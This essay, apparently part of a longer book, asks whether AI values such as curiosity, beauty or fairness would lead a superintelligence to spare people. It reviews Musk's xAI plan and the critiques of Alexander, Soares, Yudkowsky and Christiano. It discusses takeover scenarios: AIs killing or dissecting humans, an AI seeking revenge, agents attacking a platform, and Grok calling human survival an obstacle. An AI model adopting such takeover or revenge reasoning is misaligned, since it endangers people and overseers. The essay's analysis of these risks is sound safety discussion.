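Suppose one agent has 10 apples and the other four have 2 each, with *α*, the weight on having less than others, set to 5 and *β*, the weight on having more, set to 0.05. The rich agent is ahead by an average of 8, so its result counts as 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.6. Each poor agent is behind by an average of 2, since only one of its four companions has more, so its result counts as 2 − 5 × 2 = −8. Agents with the *β* term, a kind of guilt, learned to clean the river, while agents with the *α* term, a kind of envy, punished those who picked too many apples. Both terms helped the groups, but the agents had these feelings, if one can call them that, because the researchers had written them into the formula.

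AI agents have learned something like fair dealing without being given a formula for it, when they could respond to each other's conduct. Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi (2020) let learners see how others had recently behaved and choose partners before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate and to retaliate against cheats, as the theory of partner choice predicts. Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018) got a similar result in repeated games by having each agent take into account how its own moves would change what the other learned, whereas ordinary learners in the same game ended up cheating each other.

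This is evidence for convergence, because no human text was involved, but the agents converged on cooperation as a strategy for getting more reward. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they would have kept cooperating with a partner who could no longer leave or retaliate. Even this cooperation required particular conditions, such as a record of past conduct.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, given only the rules. Without human teachers, it discovered openings that human players had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them. But its designers had to make it explore unfamiliar moves, by adding random variation to its play during training and by having its search favour moves it had rarely examined. They removed the random variation for matches. Grandmasters found some of its games beautiful, although it chose moves only for their chance of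 winning.

In a 2019 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, teams of agents playing hide-and-seek kept finding new tactics without any reward for novelty. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. People might credit these discoveries to curiosity, but they came from competition, as each team's new tactic pushed the other to find one. When the researchers instead rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, the agents moved objects about but discovered less, and their behaviour was much less organised.

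## Whether an AI with these values would value people

An AI that valued beauty, novelty or fairness for its own sake would be good for people only if those values gave it a reason to keep them alive and treat them well. Elon Musk thinks curiosity would give it that reason. In July 2023, while launching his AI company xAI, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined, as Shin reports in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023).

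Musk later added beauty. On a podcast in late 2025 he named "Truth and beauty and curiosity" as the three most important things for AI, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI*. He did not define beauty, saying only that "you know it when you see it". He still gave the same reason for expecting humanity to survive, that its continuation would be more interesting than its extermination.

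Musk explained his reasoning most fully on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that understanding the universe requires minds, so an AI with that mission would want more minds, and more kinds of mind, to exist. It would also want to find out what becomes of humanity. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that people also try to understand the universe but are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have at least set aside protected zones for them. When Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find its own robots more interesting, Musk said that wiping out humanity would provide materials for only a few more robots, all identical, and would lose all the information humanity contains. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties, and he does not expect people to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are.

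Patel also asked how xAI would give these values to Grok, its chatbot. Musk talked mostly about truth. He wants Grok to reason from consistent assumptions. He also wants engineers to test its inventions against the laws of physics and researchers to look inside it for the source of its mistakes. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists were truthful about physics, and that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people.

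SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced the same month that it was buying xAI (Buntz 2026, *The 12-year quest behind the SpaceX-xAI merger*). The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's former safety team had left and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Musk proposed that the leading companies test one another's models before release, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, so he seems not to be relying on curiosity alone.

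### More interesting than rocks

Musk compares humanity with rocks and with a few extra copies of the same robot, but an AI would have many other options. As thezvi points out, an AI that found identical robots dull could make them different from one another. Also, an AI that mainly wanted to know where humanity was going would find that easiest to answer if humanity were going nowhere.

A taste for variety gives Musk a better argument. Suppose the interest an AI gets from each kind of thing grows with the square root of the resources it spends on it, so the first telescope pointed at something teaches it far more than the thousandth. Even if the AI found the best alternative a thousand times as interesting as people, it would still do best to spend about a millionth of its resources on people. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a millionth would be plenty to live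 on.

But the AI would spend this share on whatever taught it most about people, which might not be letting them live as they like. Scott Alexander makes this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find misery as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. Scientists have raised colonies of very contented rats, but once they learned what happened, they went back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study crude simulations, which would take fewer resources to maintain than a civilisation.

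Some people who study animals become fond of them, and field biologists have watched chimpanzees for decades without harming them. But sympathy and professional rules restrain these biologists, and curiosity alone would sometimes lead them to dissect an animal.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could train the right kind of curiosity into an AI, because training rewards behaviour and not motives. An AI that explored Guatemala and the moons of Neptune might really want to be certain about the position of every atom in the solar system, and the simplest way to achieve that would be to empty the solar system. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would be best satisfied by something people would find very boring. Yudkowsky's device that encrypts zeros and then reveals the key fits this description.

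Musk also preferred curiosity because nobody could agree on whose morality to program into an AI. He worried too about the Waluigi effect, in which an AI trained to be good flips into the opposite character. Alexander sees little evidence for the effect, and says that if it were real, it could also turn a curious AI into one that preferred moon dust to cities. Alexander would rather have developers train AIs to follow orders first. Musk could then order such an AI to be curious, and to stop if it started vivisecting people, whereas he could not call off an AI that wanted only to satisfy its curiosity.

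Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would be the most fascinating thing an AI could make. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also consider the hope that an AI would keep people as part of its own history, and they answer that it could preserve that history by recording how people's atoms were arranged. In the most plausible survival story they know of, distant aliens buy a copy of that record and run the people in it for their own purposes.

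### Scenery without people

A love of beauty gives an AI even less reason to preserve people. Landscape photographers, for example, often wait for walkers to leave the frame. An AI with Schmidhuber's standard of beauty would prefer whatever it could describe in the fewest bits, so it might like a crystal more than a city. Even an AI that loved portraits would not need people to pose for them.

When people protect something for its beauty, they protect the beautiful part. Conservators have taken great care of the palaces in Venice, while most of the old city's residents have moved away.

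Soares describes an extreme case in a parable reprinted in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement. A superintelligence fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows of roughly human figures performing strange dances. No two puppets make the same speech, and small changes in their surroundings can completely alter what they say. Nobody is watching, and even the AI has no experiences. Soares wrote the parable for people who expect any sufficiently complex future to be good, but the shows could also be beautiful and endlessly new without making anyone's life better.

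### Equal shares and old grievances

Fairness is more promising, because it concerns how to treat others. If an AI thought every person and every AI deserved an equal share, people would do extremely well. With 8 billion people among 10 trillion AIs, people would get 0.08% of everything. Counting only sunlight, that share would be more than a million times the light that now falls on Earth.

A fair AI might not count people at all, since fairness that grows out of bargaining gives little to those with nothing to offer. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a capable enough AI would not need people even as trading partners, because it could take them apart and use their atoms to build better partners. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are there largely because some people are fond of them.

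An AI that thought people mattered might also hold them responsible for what they had done. In October 2026 Musk said that records of Grok's training read like the thoughts of someone with a gun to their head, and that torturing a superintelligence was probably a bad idea because it might want revenge. *Пытать суперинтеллект — не лучшая затея. Он может захотеть отомстить* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that he promised to use reinforcement learning more carefully. Nobody knows whether Grok can suffer. But some language models already punish unequal splits more readily than people do, and an AI with a strong sense of fairness might judge how people treat AIs and animals such as pigs.

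### One part in a billion

An AI with even a slight concern for people might spare them, whether or not valuing beauty, novelty or fairness gave it a reason to. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, argued this in a comment on Soares's post. Soares had explained that an AI with no concern for people would kill them because it could burn the living world for fuel and use up the Sun, and because it would not want people to build a rival superintelligence. Christiano estimated that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing them.

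Christiano estimates that an AI's largest loss from keeping Earth habitable would come from delay. Building industry as fast as possible would ruin the climate, so an AI that avoided this would start expanding into space a little later. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the AI would reach fewer of them. But he guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, which would make very little difference. Another commenter added that assigning several superintelligent police to every person, to stop anyone from building a rival, would also take only a tiny share of the AI's resources.

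An AI would therefore need to care only slightly about people to spare them. If it would give up a millionth of its resources to keep humanity alive, and doing so took a billionth, it would be willing to give up a thousand times more than it needed to. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on things most of them hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. He thinks most minds with messy preferences would care a little, one way or the other, about the civilisation that made them.

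He does not find this very reassuring. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. AIs at war with one another might not spare people if doing so delayed them even a few days, because the faster side could win most of the resources. Weak AIs might kill people because they had no easier way to win. An AI might also dislike people, or want Earth in particular for a giant data centre. The danger from warring AIs is awkward for Beren, because the competition that is supposed to teach AIs fairness would also put an AI that spared people at a much greater disadvantage.

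### Caring about the right thing

Soares replied that his post was only about AIs that were completely indifferent. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to satisfy that concern with an imitation. He says people who wanted to preserve nature might still change it a great deal, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. He does not rule out that humanity would get a small future on a spare asteroid.

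He and Yudkowsky develop the reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the supplement. Even if an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", it would have to decide what that meant. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might enforce the morality of the 2020s for ever, or count every creature as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They use these examples to illustrate that there are many ways to care slightly about people, and that few would turn out well.

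Christiano answered a similar argument from Soares by saying that most people trying to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures hated the help. This answers much of the list, because people would object to being edited or passed over in favour of worms. It doesn't answer the wishes, since the people making them would get what they asked for. An AI would also have to care about people's objections, and Soares doubts that it would. Christiano points to humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has seen, who spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. But people spend far more than that on raising animals to eat, so a little kindness doesn't always decide how an animal lives.

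The dispute is partly about whether the AI would care about particular people or about qualities they have. Someone who loves novelty will exchange a good puzzle for a better one, but parents would not exchange their child for a more interesting child. If an AI cares about people because they are interesting or beautiful, something else could always be more interesting or beautiful. Christiano's small sum protects people only if the AI cares about the particular people who exist and will not accept a substitute.

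### Values with people already in them

An AI that inherited its values from human writing would be more likely to value people, because people write about these values largely in connection with other people. Most stories about fairness are about someone who was cheated. Biographers praise scientists for their curiosity, but other books describe experimenting on prisoners as a crime. An AI could learn these limits along with the values. All the Claude models in Anthropic's comparison were averse to harmful tasks, which suggests that models do learn some of these limits.

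In his essay on xAI, Alexander also sees promise in a future AI that tries to be moral in the sense that human literature gives the word, or in the sense people would give it if they were wiser and more honest with themselves. He thinks language models are surprisingly well suited to this, though he would still begin with AIs that follow orders. Soares grants in *Niceness is unnatural* that if developers could easily instil a human kind of caring, an AI might turn out fine without sharing human tastes in art or humour. He and Christiano agree that concern for people matters much more than a love of beauty.

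It is easier for an AI to learn to talk about concern for people than to have it. In September 2026 someone asked Grok whether AIs were going to kill everyone. It answered, much as Musk would, that its goals "work far better with humanity thriving than extinct". When told to argue harshly against its own answer, it called people's survival an obstacle. PJ Media's *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026) treats the second answer as a mixture of science fiction plots. People can also argue for views they don't hold, so neither answer is much evidence of what Grok would do with real power.

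Yudkowsky and Soares add that behaving kindly 95% of the time today does not make an AI 95% kind, and they expect its other preferences to distort any concern it picked up from people. Christiano thinks AIs might keep some of this concern, as people kept theirs when their circumstances changed. But he accepts that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a liability would eventually stop being kind. The behavior that developers reward after a model has learned from human writing may therefore matter as much as the writing itself.
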